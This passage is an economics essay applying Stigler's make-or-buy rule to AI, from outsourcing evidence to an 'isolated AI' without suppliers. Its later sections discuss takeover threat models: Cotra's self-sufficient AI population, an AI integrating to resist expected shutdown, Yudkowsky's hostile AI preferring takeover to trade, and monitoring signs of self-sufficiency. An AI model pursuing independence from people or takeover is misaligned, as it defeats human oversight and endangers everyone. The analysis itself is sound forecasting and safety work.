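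None of these tests covers an industry at its beginning, because statistical offices usually give a product its own category only after many firms make it, and by then suppliers have appeared. The tests therefore compare plants with some suppliers to plants with more. The evidence for Stigler's claim that firms in a new industry have to make their own materials and machines because nobody sells them still comes from histories such as those of the textile mills.

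## How AI changes what firms make and buy

A new technology can change what a firm makes and buys even if its market stays the same size. Under the earlier rule, buying is cheaper than making when *F*/*q* − *F*/*Q* > *t*. Today's AI systems could lower *F*, the fixed cost of a stage, by writing code or drafting contracts, which is part of the work that once needed a department. They could also change *t*, the transaction cost, by looking for suppliers, reading contracts and checking deliveries.

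The table uses the numbers given earlier for the rule, with four firms that each need 1,000 units a year. The fixed cost starts at 120,000, the transaction cost at 80 a unit and the variable cost at 5.

| | Making, per unit | Buying, per unit | Cheaper to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 125 | 115 | buy |
| Fixed cost halves | 65 | 100 | make |
| Transaction cost halves | 125 | 75 | buy |
| Both halve | 65 | 60 | buy |

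If AI lowers the costs of making and buying in the same proportion, the cheaper choice stays the same. Whether firms shift toward making or buying depends on which cost falls by a larger proportion.

### Broadband in France

Broadband internet is the best-measured precedent for a technology that lowers the cost of dealing with other firms. Between 1999 and 2007, France Télécom, the national telephone company, upgraded its local exchanges one area at a time. *Technological Change and Domestic Outsourcing* (Bergeaud, Mazet-Sonilhac and colleagues, 2021) compared newly connected towns with towns of similar density in the same département that were not yet connected. The two groups had followed similar trends before connection.

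Five years after broadband arrived, spending on outside services had risen by 9 per cent relative to firms' wage bills, and workplaces employed fewer kinds of worker. Before broadband arrived, 6.5 per cent of IT specialists and consultants in the average town worked for companies that specialised in those services, and broadband raised that share by about one percentage point. For cleaners, guards, drivers and logistics workers, the share was 18 per cent, and broadband raised it by about two points.

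Much of the rise in spending came from new firms, which bought more services than the firms that closed. Spending within existing workplaces rose by only 3 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A firm that already has its own IT department may keep it long after a new firm would choose to buy the service.

The study does not isolate the effect of transaction costs. Broadband also made firms more productive, and in the model of Bergeaud and colleagues this is the main reason they outsource more. Firms share some of their gains with their own employees, so a growing firm finds outside workers relatively cheap. The wage data fit this explanation. Cleaners, guards and drivers who moved to a contractor earned about 4 per cent less an hour at first, while IT specialists and consultants eventually earned about 4 per cent more. Part of the saving on cleaning may therefore have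 come from lower pay rather than specialisation. The published version of the paper (Bergeaud, Malgouyres and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern of outsourcing and wages.

### Checking an AI supplier

In *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?*, a 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith questions the common expectation that AI will lead firms to outsource more, as the internet did. He agrees that an AI system can investigate a possible contractor in moments and monitor its work afterwards. But a fraudster can also use AI to invent a payroll company, build its website and write reviews that make it look honest. The BBC has reported on foreign sellers who used AI-generated pictures and life stories to pose as small British family businesses. Buyers can use AI to detect such fakes, but checking may be expensive if the fakes keep improving.

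Noah Smith's other point is that a buyer may have to check even an honest supplier more than once. People have roughly the same skills and character from one month to the next, so a buyer who has found a good contractor can rely on them for some time. Today's AI agents have not yet shown that they can keep the same goals and abilities for months or years, and if they change, the buyer has to check them again.

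Suppose checking a supplier costs 12,000 and a firm buys 1,000 units a year. If one check is good for three years, it costs 4 a unit. If the firm has to repeat it every month, it costs 144 a unit. Before AI, the four firms in the table save 90 a unit by sharing a supplier, so with monthly checks they would go back to making the input.

A specialised inspector could check suppliers for the whole market and spread the cost across it, as Chicago's grain inspectors did for wheat. But an AI supplier may be running a different model a week after inspection, whereas wheat keeps its grade. Noah Smith's argument therefore depends on how stable AI agents turn out to be, and he doesn't measure the cost of checking them. He expects many one-person businesses where trust matters little and a few giant companies where it matters a lot.

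### Smaller firms

Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, found that American startups built around AI had 25 per cent fewer employees than other startups of the same age in the same industry. They also had a larger share of engineers and a smaller share of managers and junior staff, yet investors valued them about as highly. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, the 25 per cent gap comes from nearly 2,900 startups backed by the American investment programme Y Combinator, and the gap was 12 per cent in a broader sample of venture-backed companies.

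These figures do not measure how many stages a firm performs. Suppose two companies each have 100 employees, 25 of whom answer customers' questions. One replaces those 25 with an outside call centre, and the other replaces them with its own software. Both now have 75 employees, but only the second still performs that stage itself. A third company with 75 employees might use AI to do the bookkeeping it used to buy from an accountant, and so become more integrated without hiring anyone.

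Smaller firms could still affect suppliers if there are more of them. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that startups whose work AI could do cut staff within two quarters of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and that new firms offset the cuts. Under the rule, many small buyers suit a specialised supplier better than a few large ones. But *q* measures how much of an input a firm needs, so a company with few employees may have a small *q* for payroll work and a large one for computing.

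### Lawyers

Legal work allows a more direct test, because companies can either employ lawyers or hire law firms. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, use a rule similar to the one above. A company does a type of legal work itself if it needs more than *F*/(*p* − *c*) hours of it a year, where *F* is the company's fixed cost, *p* is the outside price per hour and *c* is the company's own cost per hour. With a fixed cost of $200,000, an outside price of $500 and an in-house cost of $300, the threshold is 1,000 hours. If AI halves the fixed cost, the threshold falls to 500 hours. If law firms then use AI too and cut their price to $400, it returns to 1,000.

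American companies were hiring more of their own lawyers long before generative AI. The share of employed private-sector lawyers working outside law firms rose from 22.8 per cent in 2010 to 28.7 per cent in 2019, and was 29.0 per cent in 2024. Industries that adopted AI faster did not add more in-house lawyers than other industries. Zhang and colleagues, who work for an AI company that publishes some of the tests they cite, suggest that the tools are still too unreliable for complex work. In October 2026 the best system fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks in one demanding legal test.

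Surveys, by contrast, suggest that companies are moving legal work in-house. In an Association of Corporate Counsel survey, reported in Law360's *In-House Teams Increasing GenAI Use, Relying Less On Firms*, 64 per cent of respondents expected to rely less on law firms and bring more work in-house. Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *AI & the Legal Profession* reports that 65 per cent of legal departments are already doing so, but also that profits at the hundred largest American law firms have risen by about 54 per cent since 2019. The surveys and the findings of Zhang and colleagues could both be right if AI lets in-house lawyers do more work without more colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues count lawyers rather than the work they do. Their data also end in 2024.

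Some of the work may also be moving between outside suppliers. In 2025 revenue at the hundred largest firms grew by 13 per cent, but hours billed hardly grew in a sample of fifty of them, and cheaper firms gained hours faster. Zhang and colleagues think clients may be sending routine work to cheaper firms and keeping the expensive ones for work they cannot easily place elsewhere.

More individuals now do their own legal work. Excluding prisoners' petitions, the share of civil cases in American federal courts with at least one party who had no lawyer stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent from 2005 to 2022. It reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, and the rise was largest in suits that need a lot of drafting. Household spending on legal services did not fall, so some of these people would probably not have hired a lawyer anyway. Like Adam Smith's Highland farmers, they do without a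 specialist, but AI has made the work easier.

### Freelancers

AI seems to have replaced some purchases from freelancers. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used the records of his employer, the payments company Ramp, to follow firms that had bought work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022. The marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half the firms had stopped using the marketplaces by the spring of 2025.

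When an employee uses an AI model to write product descriptions that a freelancer used to write, the firm has brought that stage in-house. But it now buys the model's output from a developer, much as a shirtmaker that starts weaving must buy yarn. Stevens estimates that for each dollar they cut from spending on freelancers, the firms most dependent on freelancers spent 3 cents more on AI, and firms in the next group spent 30 cents more. Neither figure includes the pay of the employees who now do the work. The most dependent firms were also spending less on freelancers just before ChatGPT appeared than in late 2021, so part of the fall may have started without it. Spending on AI rose by more than five times as much as spending on freelancers fell, so most of the increase must have gone to other uses.

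Buying AI services also complicates the usual measure of vertical integration, value added divided by sales. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) points out that these services are intermediate purchases, which do not count towards value added. Suppose a firm sells goods for £100 and buys £40 of inputs, so its ratio is 60 per cent. If it replaces £10 of freelance work with £3 of AI, the ratio rises to 67 per cent. If it replaces £10 of its own employees' work with £3 of AI, the ratio falls to 57 per cent, though the firm still performs the same stages of production.

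### Software

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision, lower the fixed cost of making software. In the first quarter of 2026 an index of American software companies fell by about 25 per cent, as investors worried that customers would start building software they used to buy. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) argues that this fear is exaggerated for most business software.

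AI agents make programs cheaper to write, but buying a program can still cost less than building one, partly because most of the cost comes after the program is written. By a common rule of thumb, 60 to 80 per cent goes on running, correcting and changing it. Suppose a program costs 100 to write and 300 to maintain. If agents cut the cost of writing it by 90 per cent, the total falls from 400 to 310. Even without agents, a vendor that sells the same program to a hundred customers spends only 4 on each. Agents also reduce the cost of maintenance, but people still have to check the code and take responsibility for its mistakes, and vendors can use the same agents. Klotz expects firms to build more simple tools and more programs that suit only their own business, while still buying software for regulated or critical work. His argument is conceptual and he offers no new data.

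A firm that builds its own software this way depends on the developer of the AI model. Klotz thinks it depends less on that developer than it would on a software vendor, because several developers sell comparable models and the firm keeps its code if it switches. In Williamson's terms, the risk of hold-up is smaller because the asset is less specific to one supplier.

Surveys show that some firms have begun to build software instead of buying it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a survey in which 32 per cent of respondents said that their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the function with coding agents. Retool's *Build vs buy* (2026) found that 35 per cent had already replaced a purchased product, but Retool sells tools for building software, and the 817 people surveyed were its own "customers and builders".

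Spending data do not yet show firms turning away from vendors. Malo and colleagues found that purchased software's share of American investment had grown. Futurum Group's *Enterprises Maintain 56% Build-In-House Preference Despite SaaS Strengths* (2026) reports that 56.0 per cent of IT managers preferred to build most of their applications in the first half of 2026, almost unchanged from 56.6 per cent six months earlier. Software sales can grow even if a third of organisations have each skipped one purchase. Firms may also be building small tools that nobody would have sold them, which adds to what they make without reducing what they buy.

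Cheaper programming could even favour specialists. *The Headless Firm* (2026) gives the example of a company that sells an AI agent for legal research. The company has to keep up with new regulations, update its models and improve its tests, but it can spread the cost over hundreds of clients, whereas a firm with its own agent has to pay for all of this itself. This is Stigler's argument with upkeep as the fixed cost. Coding agents would weaken the argument only if they also made upkeep cheap.

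### The AI industry as a young industry

The companies that develop AI models supply all these firms, and they must also decide what to make and buy. Stigler expected a young industry to make its own materials and machines because nobody sells them, but AI developers could buy their most important machine from the start. Researchers trained early deep-learning models on graphics chips that Nvidia had designed for video games, much as the first carmakers used ball bearings developed for bicycles.

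Developers began designing chips later, when they could already buy them. Google has used its own AI chips since 2015. Its engineers later said that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have had to double its computing capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips, and in October 2025 OpenAI announced that it was designing one with the chip company Broadcom. That month Anthropic said it would use up to a million of Google's chips.

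Nvidia's market power and the size of the buyers explain better than a lack of suppliers why companies such as Google design their own AI chips. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's sales were about four times what its products cost to make. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, and designing a substitute costs $1.5 billion. A company that designs its own saves $30,000 per chip, so it breaks even at 50,000 chips. Google can easily use that many, but a startup can't.

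Developers that design their own chips pay other firms to make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and its newest factories cost roughly $20 billion or more each. TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, from the Dutch company ASML, the only firm that sells them. These buyers depend heavily on one supplier, so hold-up and high mark-ups give them a reason to integrate. They still buy because one developer's orders could hardly fill a new TSMC factory and the suppliers' skills took decades to build.

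AI developers both make and buy data-centre capacity. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta build their own data centres and rent more. OpenAI's Stargate project, announced in January 2025, relies on partners including Oracle and SoftBank, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres to be built with Fluidstack.

AI developers have become involved in producing electricity, and scarcity explains this better than the youth of the AI industry does, since electricity has had specialised suppliers for more than a century. Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis because the grid could not deliver enough power in time. Scarcity also explains why radio makers bought cabinet factories under wartime price controls. Microsoft instead signed a twenty-year contract in 2024 for the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, much as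 some power stations sign long contracts with a coal mine rather than own it.

Training data comes closest to Stigler's account of growth, in which specialists take over a stage of production as the market expands. Developers need people to label examples, write model answers and judge a model's work, and companies such as Scale AI grew by doing this for several developers at once. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, and OpenAI and Google reportedly began to move their work elsewhere, much as a shirtmaker might avoid buying yarn from a rival. Specialised testers have appeared too, including those whose legal tests Zhang and colleagues cite. They have not necessarily taken over testing, because developers still test their own models. Customers also have a reason to use them that is separate from market growth, since they want results from someone who is not selling the model.

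No single explanation covers all these stages, and there are too few very large firms to tell which explanation matters most. Demand for AI and the size of the leading developers have grown together, so nobody can separate the effect of a larger market from that of larger buyers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also ran data centres for other businesses before the AI boom, which may be why they build more themselves. Contract prices between developers and their suppliers are mostly private, so outsiders cannot measure mark-ups or transaction costs.

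Smaller developers would provide a better comparison. They pay Nvidia's prices and depend on it at least as much as Google does, so if fear of hold-up were the main reason for designing chips, they would want to design their own too. Most of them buy or rent Nvidia's chips, which suggests that the fixed cost of designing a chip determines which firms do it. But a small company might want its own chip and be unable to raise the money.

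## What market size predicts for an isolated AI

Even a small AI developer can buy electricity, screws and computer chips from firms that sell them to many other customers. An advanced AI system might one day lack that option. It might run equipment where suppliers cannot easily reach it, people might refuse to deal with it, or, in the extreme case, no people might be left. Here, an isolated AI means an advanced AI system, together with the equipment it runs, that has few or no outside suppliers that can meet its needs.

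Whether an isolated AI should make something itself or buy it depends on how much it needs and how much everyone else needs, and the two affect the choice in opposite ways. Stigler's theory therefore doesn't imply that the AI should make everything itself just because its market has only one customer. Stigler did not consider such a case, and no isolated AI exists to test the theory on, so the four predictions below are inferences from the cost rule, with invented numbers.

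### Four situations

Under the rule, buying an input is cheaper than making it when *F*/*q* − *F*/*Q* > *t*, where *q* is the amount the AI needs and *Q* is the total that a supplier could sell, including to the AI. As before, the fixed cost *F* is 120,000 a year, the variable cost is 5 a unit and the transaction cost *t* is 80 a unit.

| Situation | AI's need | Supplier's total sales | Making, per unit | Buying, per unit | Cheaper to |
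|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else uses the input | 1,000 | 1,000 | 125 | 205 | make |
| Many industries use the input | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 125 | 85 | buy |
| No supplier will deal with the AI | 1,000 | none | 125 | impossible | make |
| The AI needs a great deal | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 65 | 85 | make |

When nobody else uses an input, a supplier has to recover its whole fixed cost from the AI, which also pays for dealing with the supplier. If the AI is as good at the work as anyone else, it does better to make the input itself. This might be the case for a replacement joint for a robot of its own design. But a supplier with a fixed cost of only 30,000 could provide the joint for 115 a unit, including the cost of dealing, and the AI should then buy it. Few inputs are unique at every stage of production. A machine shop might cut the joint on the same lathe that it uses for other customers'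 parts.

An input that many industries use is cheap, because the other buyers have already paid for most of the factory that makes it. The AI should therefore buy ordinary steel and screws if it can, however strange its own activities are.

If no supplier will deal with it, the AI pays 125, the same as for the unusual joint, but it must now make every input itself, including the ordinary ones. Suppose it has resources worth 1.2 million a year and needs 100 units of each input. If it could trade for standard inputs, 100 units of each would cost about 8,500, and it could afford 140 inputs. With a dedicated machine for each input, 100 units would cost 120,500, and it could afford only nine. With cruder methods, which have a fixed cost of 1,000 and a variable cost of 300 a unit, it could afford 38. So the AI makes everything it uses, as Stigler would expect, but it uses far fewer inputs and pays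 more for each.

In the last row, the AI's own need exceeds the limit *F*/*t* (1,500 units here), so buying is no longer worthwhile, however large the outside market is.

This is the least certain of the four predictions, because Indian plants bought more of their inputs as they grew. Boehm and Oberfield attribute this to search costs that do not rise with the size of the order. If dealing with a supplier costs the AI a flat 80,000 a year instead of 80 a unit, it keeps buying until it takes a third of the supplier's sales. Few Indian plants are likely to have bought that large a share, but a very large AI might.

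"Market size" therefore includes both other people's demand, which lowers the AI's cost of buying, and the AI's own demand, which lowers its cost of producing. Stigler's prediction concerns industries of many firms, where growth brings a supplier more customers. When an isolated AI grows, only its own demand rises. It can divide the work more finely among its own machines, but it never reaches the phase in which independent specialists take over, unless its copies start to act as separate owners and trade with one another.

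A shirtmaker that needs little yarn can still run a large spinning mill if it sells the surplus to its rivals, but an isolated AI has nobody to sell to. Even an AI with willing suppliers cannot buy from them unless it has something to offer in return. Young observed that the same is true of whole economies, where people can buy only as much as they can produce.

### Small economies that copy large ones

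The nearest human case is a small country that adopts the methods of a large one. In 1951 many poorer countries were importing the latest American machines. Stigler thought American methods would often be too specialised to be profitable at a small scale, and that small countries' schools could not supply the narrowly trained people those methods need. At best, these countries could copy how Americans made things that year, but not how Americans would change their methods the next, so he concluded that their economies would be "very rigid".

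An isolated AI might become rigid in the same way. Suppose a new machine costs 500,000 to develop and build, and saves 1 on every unit of a product. In an economy that makes ten million units a year, the machine pays for itself in less than three weeks. An AI that needs 100,000 units a year would need five years to recover the cost, so it may well keep the old method. Unlike a small country, it couldn't import the machine once someone else had developed it.

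Stigler supported his point with the passage in which Franklin calls a workman abroad "lost without his fellows". Franklin went on to say that a complete set of skilled workers is very hard to persuade to emigrate, and that the ones who do come tend to be idle or drunk. Even if a king pays to bring over a good set, they find "so many things wanting to carry on the trade" that they lose heart. Then some die or desert, and the rest cannot continue without them.

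An AI with the right skills could avoid most of this. It would not have to persuade anyone to emigrate, and if one copy failed it could start another. In this respect it would be more like Samuel Slater, who built spinning machines from memory. But it would still lack the things "wanting to carry on the trade", because they are materials and equipment from other trades.

### What copying changes

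*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, suggests that a company staffed by AIs could spread the cost of training an expert over thousands of copies. This would make it worth training each expert far more deeply than any human. The company could also copy whole teams that work well together. Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, is only 25 per cent sure that the essay is roughly right.

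In the cost rule, copying lowers the part of the fixed cost spent on acquiring skill. Suppose that skill accounts for 90,000 of the 120,000 and machinery for the other 30,000, and that copying cuts the cost of skill to 10,000. Making 1,000 units now costs 45 a unit instead of 125, while buying still costs about 85 even if the supplier uses the same AI. Making becomes cheaper than buying once the AI needs more than 500 units, rather than 1,500. Copying therefore favours making where skill is the main expense, as in design, law or programming.

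Free skill does much less for a chip factory that costs $20 billion. If skill accounted for a tenth of the cost, getting it free would still leave $18 billion to spread over the chips. A mine also needs shafts, pumps and roads before it produces anything, and Young's industrial dictator likewise had to wait for such things to be built.

Copies can also specialise in different tasks. Patel expects, for example, data-centre operators with a deep understanding of every component in their building. Smith's Highland nailer could not sell a year's output of nails, but a robot would not need to, because it could run a nailmaker's software for an hour and a baker's for the rest of the day. Two of the three gains Smith found in the pin workshop, practice at one task and the time saved by not changing tasks, would matter much less to such a robot.

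The other gain, which Young considered the most important, came from machines. If an isolated AI needs 200 pins a day and its pin machinery can make 48,000, the machinery stands idle more than 99 per cent of the time, no matter how well the copies divide the work. Although the copies can replace lost skills, they can make up for lost demand only if they need a great many pins.

Patel also asks why a company that can copy any worker would ever pay another firm's mark-up. Following Coase, he expects much larger firms, since identical copies could share what they know with almost no misunderstanding. But he doubts that one firm would take over everything, because a company's internal plans can drift from what is useful, and he thinks market profits and losses correct them. An AI that makes everything for itself lacks this check. It can test whether a bridge stands up, but it has no competitor's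 price to show that it could have built the bridge with half the resources.

### Could AI systems do without people?

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts the effects of advanced AI, proposed a milestone called a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, along with physical infrastructure such as chips, power stations and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair the power grid, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings to house the chips. Cotra thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

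She is interested in the milestone because AI systems might kill everyone. If they did so before they were self-sufficient, they would also destroy themselves.

The isolation here is complete, but the scale is much larger than a Highland farm's. Cotra expects companies throughout the AI supply chain to automate their work as soon as AIs can do it, and she thinks AI companies can try to integrate vertically if some suppliers are slow. Her AIs would start with existing mines and factories. In terms of the cost rule, they would have lost every outside supplier, but their own demand might be enough to run large plants cheaply.

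Without human customers, an AI population would probably have enough demand for some plants but not others. It might still keep a chip factory running at full capacity, because it would want the chips. A steelworks, a port or a maker of some rare solvent depends partly on people who buy cars, houses and medicines. The AIs would have to run such plants far below capacity, build smaller ones or find substitutes.

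In Cotra and Lee's debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. One reason is that new machines spread slowly. Six years before the debate, Lee wrote about small delivery robots that worked well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still are not. He thinks that even after someone builds a humanoid robot as capable as a person, it would take ten to twenty years to produce hundreds of millions that are cheap and easy to repair.

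Lee also doubts that the AIs would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AIs on this knowledge, because chip factories cannot keep up with demand. She also expects AIs to become much better at working things out by trial and error.

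Lee's other main objection is that a modern economy uses many products, each with many inputs of its own. If one of those inputs comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do whatever the machines cannot. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added that companies have less reason to automate the obscure stages of production far upstream of the chips.

Tacit knowledge and the number of inputs are separate obstacles. Once one AI has learned to run a lithography machine, copying it spreads the fixed cost of learning over every such machine. But a population that has to make ten thousand inputs incurs a separate fixed cost for each one. Cotra's answer to this is general-purpose robots that can mine, build and repair, much as a single language model learned to write essays, answer history questions and program.

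In the earlier example, an AI with 1.2 million a year could afford dedicated machines for only nine inputs. Suppose a general-purpose factory costs 1 million a year and can make any of 100 inputs at 15 a unit. Making 100 units of each would cost 1.15 million. The variable cost per unit is three times as high, but the fixed cost is spread over many products instead of many customers. A general-purpose factory can therefore make up for a small market, provided it can make all of those inputs.

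Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines, with a person doing the last one per cent of the job, because that is usually cheaper than a humanoid robot. This may well be right while people are available. If so, companies might never pay to automate the last one per cent, and the AIs would not be self-sufficient even if they were clever enough to be. Cotra's definition depends on what companies have installed as well as on what AI can do, so Lee and Cotra disagree partly about robots and partly about what companies will find worth buying.

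Cotra and Lee disagree less about how many people AI systems need now. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls, because a few thousand people might be few enough to coerce. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions even if an AI directed unskilled workers through earpieces.

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra marks three points on the path. AIs reach "adequacy" in a sector when they can produce something without people, however slowly. They reach "parity" when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without people. An isolated AI that makes a few things at high cost would be at adequacy. Until supremacy, it would produce more with human trading partners or workers than without them.

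### Hanson's UberTool

Cotra's AIs would have to be self-sufficient, but in November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson described a company that cuts itself off by choice. In a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he imagined that this company, UberTool, had found a set of tools that help improve one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, and uses each generation of tools to build the next. When its costs are low enough, it enters most industries and dominates them. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

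One reader objected that tools have never improved in this way, since their makers have always needed outside money and feedback. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who became Hanson's main opponent, thought the tools would have to be an innovation on the scale of human brains or industry. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later republished the debate that followed as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

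In his next post, Hanson named the American engineer Douglas Engelbart as the person who had come closest to such a plan. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

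Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled ahead of the world, but drew a different lesson. A company that produces only one per cent of the progress it relies on gains little from improving its own work, because a 50 per cent improvement speeds up the whole by only half a per cent. In *Total Nano Domination* (2008), he added that an UberTool company cannot improve the chips and electricity it buys. The more stages it performs itself, the more its improvements can build on one another. He acknowledged that such a company would find it very expensive to build a chip plant as good as Intel's and a power station as cheap as the utility's.

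The cost rule leaves out this reason to integrate because it compares costs at a single date. Suppose a company's product costs £100 a unit (£10 for its own work and £90 for what it buys) and would cost £150 if the company did everything itself. If its tools halve the cost of its own work each year and its suppliers' prices stay the same, then after a year the product would cost £95 if the company kept buying and £75 if it did everything itself. But if the tools cut costs by only 10 per cent a year, and suppliers cut theirs by 5 per cent a year without the tools, doing everything itself would take nine years to become cheaper than buying. The argument therefore depends on the AI improving much faster than its suppliers and being able to apply its improvements to every stage, including mining and construction.

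Hanson answered with extracts from *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999), in which he had argued that people who think about the future expect too much independence, perhaps because human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. He noted that self-sufficient colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier than colonies in space, yet hardly anyone wants to build them. He wrote that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but that groups that trade do too, and stay far ahead. He thought self-sufficiency was possible but that people would seldom find it worthwhile.

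Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about nanotechnology, which might one day allow a small factory to build almost anything from individual atoms, making it an extreme case of a general-purpose machine. Yudkowsky thought a group with such a factory might no longer need outside suppliers of energy or materials. Hanson noted that manufacturing accounted for about 15 per cent of American output, and its physical equipment for only about 5 per cent. Cheap equipment would save only the 5 per cent unless AI also ran the rest of the process, including quality control and repairs. An advanced AI could presumably do that, so this objection is weaker for an isolated AI than it was for a human company in 1999.

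Hanson's more lasting point is that automation does not require self-sufficiency, because different groups might each automate one part of production and ship the results to one another. Yudkowsky replied that computers mostly do their own hard calculations on general-purpose chips, even though sending the work to distant specialised machines would cost very little. He admitted that this proved nothing about factories. He also expected self-sufficiency to come gradually, since a factory might make 90 per cent of itself and still need "one last expensive computer chip" from somebody else.

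### Distrust

An AI choosing between making and buying an input would consider the risk of losing its supplier as well as the cost. Suppose an AI saves 40,000 a year by buying a standard input, but would lose 2 million if the supplier suddenly stopped deliveries. A one in fifty chance of this each year cancels the saving. An AI that expected people to try to shut it down might put the chance much higher, and would then make inputs that a trusting firm of the same size would buy. Suppliers may also be wary of selling chips or power to an AI they fear, since this makes it stronger.

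Yudkowsky thought an AI with goals hostile to people's might not want to trade at all. In the 2008 debate he imagined one that had just gained a decisive lead in technology. It would get a payoff of 10 from sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 from taking over the universe, so it would take over. He assumed these numbers, and in doing so assumed that an AI with such a lead would no longer depend on anyone. For an AI that needs other people's factories to keep running, attempting a takeover might yield much less than 10.

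Hanson replied that people can see any new technology as a winner-take-all war, and that each side then has to prepare for war because it expects the other to. He preferred that companies let themselves depend on one another, expecting others to do the same. Such dependence is valuable partly because it is hard to end. But it protects people only while the AI needs them, and a company or an AI that expects a fight has a reason to end the dependence early.

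Cotra suggests watching for signs that an AI system is trying to become more self-sufficient. The cost rule gives some guidance on what would count. A power station beside a data centre is weak evidence, because developers already build them where connecting to the grid takes too long. A very large system designing its own chips is also weak evidence, since Google does this to save money. It would be more suspicious if an AI set out to make small quantities of an ordinary input at several times the price reliable suppliers charge.
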